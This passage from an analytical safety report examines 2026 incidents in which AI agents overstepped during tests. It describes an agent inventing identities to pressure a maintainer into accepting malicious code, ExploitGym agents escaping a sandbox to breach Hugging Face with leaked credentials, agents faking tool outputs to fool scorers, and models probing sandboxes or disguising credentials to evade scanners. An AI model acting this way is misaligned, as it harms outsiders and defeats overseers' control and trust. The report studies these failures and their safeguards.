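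Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often each model oversteps, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and messages on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them.

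Most of the actions were part of a single agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When the code was challenged in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without a specific instruction.

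The agents did not break out of their sandbox or disobey any instruction. AISI's testers had expected them to leave outsiders alone but had not told them to, and it had not been clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed to be told.

AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools. A gate that allowed downloads from a list of approved sites and blocked all other traffic would have stopped these actions without judging their content. It would also have made the test less realistic, since a human attacker can use the whole internet. Judging each action separately would have been harder, because programmers open accounts and propose code changes every day.

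One gate did check the decisive step, but it was the project's own. A maintainer had to approve all code before the project accepted it, whoever proposed it. The agent responded by trying to deceive the maintainer. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### An enforced boundary with a gap in it

OpenAI had an incident while testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that it ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and left out the safeguards it uses in its products, including cyber classifiers and Auto-review, the gate that checks Codex's riskier tool calls. The task instructions allowed the agents to use only one specified flaw in the target program.

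The isolation was enforced but incomplete. The sandboxes got software packages from a shared internal service. Agents used that service to exchange messages and, from 8 July, to reach the internet. They found other people's login credentials exposed online and used them to get into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for its users and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July.

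Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

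To prevent this, a gate would have had to cover every request to the package service as well as every direct connection to the internet. Moon and Varshney rely on a sandbox for this coverage, but here the sandbox failed. A proof about an action gate inside the sandbox would have remained valid while the agents acted through the package service.

The agents also learned to tamper with the record of their own tool calls. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked outputs in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, always in small tests. The most advanced technique let an agent appear to run one command while it ran another. A gate that read only the apparent command would have approved something that never ran, so the gate has to be where the agent can't alter what happens after the check. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors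 use. That is hard to reconcile with the faked outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless its graders and monitors use different records.

Staff had chances to stop the agents earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found an earlier message board, but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the package service. They rebuilt it and restarted the cyber evaluations two days later. A gate that passes doubtful cases to a person would have depended on people making the same kind of decision.

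### An instruction backed by a sandbox

The third case comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub and published its method.

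The sandbox blocked outside access, which should have prevented this, but the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness and found one. Earlier models had faced the same block and given up on the submission.

OpenAI had both an instruction and an enforced barrier, but neither prevented the GitHub post. To block it, a gate would have had to cover every outgoing connection, including any that the sandbox's designers didn't know about. The violation would have been easy to detect, because an exact rule that allowed messages only to Slack would have excluded the post whatever it contained.

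OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The harm was slight only because the post contained a training method rather than private data.

### How much would the missing safeguards have caught?

OpenAI argues that its products would have handled the Hugging Face agents much better. When it repeated ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software from its products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI also ran Auto-review on records from the incident and found that the gate would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested.

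This is encouraging, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it was testing its own gate after the event. Auto-review examines only calls that need elevated permissions, so its coverage depends on which calls count as elevated. Blocking "most" may also not be enough when a blocked agent can try again, and a replay doesn't test for that.

The number of agents makes a small gap more serious. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding an open route. If their searches are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

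1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%.

Once that agent posts the route on a shared board, the other 1,199 no longer have to find it themselves. In the actual attack, one agent found working credentials and posted them for everyone, and hundreds of agents later switched to the attack after others shared a way in.

None of the incidents gives a miss rate for an action gate, because no gate checked what the agents sent to the internet in AISI's test, and OpenAI had removed Auto-review from the ExploitGym runs. The tasks also encouraged agents to overstep. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AISI had misconfigured some of its prompts, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also overstepped in other runs where they had the instructions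 they needed.

AISI says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. But the behaviour extends beyond the incidents at two laboratories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. A list of incidents has no denominator, though, so it can't show how common they are.

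### Honest error, misalignment or something else?

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it named agents with goals of their own as one possible danger but wrote that it did not see them in practice. OpenAI likewise said in its first account of the Hugging Face attack that its models had no malicious intent and were acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", Fortune (2026) reported in July. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

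By late August OpenAI had changed its wording. Its technical report refers to "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes actions that were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The later statements don't quite contradict the earlier ones, because an agent that doesn't intend damage can still behave in a way its developer would never have approved.

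The best evidence of the agents' goals is their written reasoning, though it may not fully reflect what caused their behaviour. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60% were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, and roughly 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, made these classifications, and the investigators did not check them carefully.

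The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI wanted to measure their ability, and a faked pass would have spoiled the measurement. In this report's terms, these agents were misaligned because they knowingly pursued an end that their developer did not intend, though that end was only a passing mark and not the kind of private ambition people usually associate with misalignment.

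Some agents went further and sacrificed their own chance of passing to help the others, running experiments that could end their run so that the rest could learn from the results. Nobody had assigned them this goal. OpenAI believes it grew out of training in which agents had to work together through an official tool. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some cheating. In one exercise, an agent received credit for copying a hidden program it had got hold of and was supposed to recreate.

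Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, but none tried to alert a human. One declined to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering.

| | Main aim | Awareness of the limit | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
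| Main agent in AISI's test | To solve the assigned challenge | Unclear when it understood that it was acting on real people | Deceived people outside the test |
| Hugging Face agents | To get a passing score | Many wrote that the attack was out of scope | Mostly from scorers and security software, rarely from people |
| NanoGPT model | To submit its result as the contest asked | It had an instruction and met a block | None reported; it posted publicly |

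The NanoGPT case is closest to an honest mistake. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so the model may have lost track of the order to use only Slack, as Yue's email agent seems to have lost track of her instructions. But forgetting does not explain why a model would spend an hour getting around a block.

AISI's main agent is harder to classify. It pursued the goal that AISI had set, which would make it overeager and so a case of honest error, although "honest" poorly describes an agent that invented people to deceive a stranger. Under Shah and colleagues' broader definition, it would be misaligned if it knowingly caused harm, but AISI has mixed evidence on whether it thought the people involved were fictional.

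A third description fits all three cases better. The agents got their goal from the task or from how it would be graded, and they treated limits as obstacles to completing it. They did not need a lasting goal of their own. The Hugging Face agents also did not fail in the scattered way that Hägele and colleagues expect of future AI, since hundreds of them worked towards the same end for days. However, they were reading the same message board, so they should not be counted as hundreds of independent examples.

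### Why a well-meaning agent can defeat a gate

For a gate, what the agent does after a refusal matters more than the name of its motive. In the earlier example of the bookkeeper's assistant, the gate stopped 85.5% of errors and the other 14.5% got through, on the assumption that a blocked agent gives up. Now let *q* be the chance that it instead goes on to find and use the open route, a stored bank password. The share of errors that end in harm becomes

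14.5% + 85.5% × *q*.

If *q* is one half, this is about 57%. If *q* is 1, every error gets through, as does every attempt by an adversary who knows the password. If the assistant sincerely believes that the bookkeeper wants the invoice paid, that belief protects the firm only if it leads the assistant to stop and ask when the gate blocks the payment.

The incidents suggest that *q* rises with ability and time. Older OpenAI models stopped at the sandbox that the new one got through. In ExploitGym, agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. One of the main reasons to expect gates to work well against errors is that a mistaken agent has no reason to look for another route. The incidents weaken this argument, because a persistent agent has a reason to look for another route as soon as the gate blocks its first one.

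The motive still affects which other remedies work. An agent trying to complete a legitimate task may stay within its limits if it has clearer instructions, a task it can solve, or an easy way to report that it is stuck. The Hugging Face agents also wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning, so software that read this reasoning could have caught them. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An agent trying to hide a goal from its developer might not leave such evidence.

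### From single actions to whole sequences

OpenAI responded to the long-running model's behaviour by pausing access to it and changing what its safeguards examine. In another incident that had shown why this was needed, the model was working on a problem when it noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to retrieve them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. It told the user that it was getting around the scanner. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the result.

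OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reads the whole record of a session as it develops. Unlike an ordinary action gate, which checks whether the next action is allowed, the monitor assesses what the actions so far are leading to and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

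The monitor and a transfer cap both use history, but the monitor has to judge purpose, so it has the weaknesses of any rule that depends on judgment. It also leaves the final decision to the user, who could press continue if he wanted the harm.

An agent that keeps trying can get past a gate that checks one action at a time, but its persistence also gives a monitor that checks sequences of actions more time to catch it. The NanoGPT model tested its sandbox for an hour before it posted anything. The Hugging Face agents had internet access for about three days before they ran code on the company's systems. By contrast, the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds and a single request.

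To test the monitor and its other new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it did no damage because it timed out. OpenAI gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate, and the model did not always repeat its original behaviour in the replays.

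OpenAI then restored limited internal access, and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. That same day, its investigators concluded that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. Those agents were running in research evaluations, but OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work. A monitor's coverage therefore matters as much as how accurately it judges actions. OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload where a model has tools, and AISI is adding monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a test.

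OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. For the most severe alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the activity. A pause after an hour would have been soon enough to interrupt the Hugging Face attack, but would be too late to stop a bank transfer.
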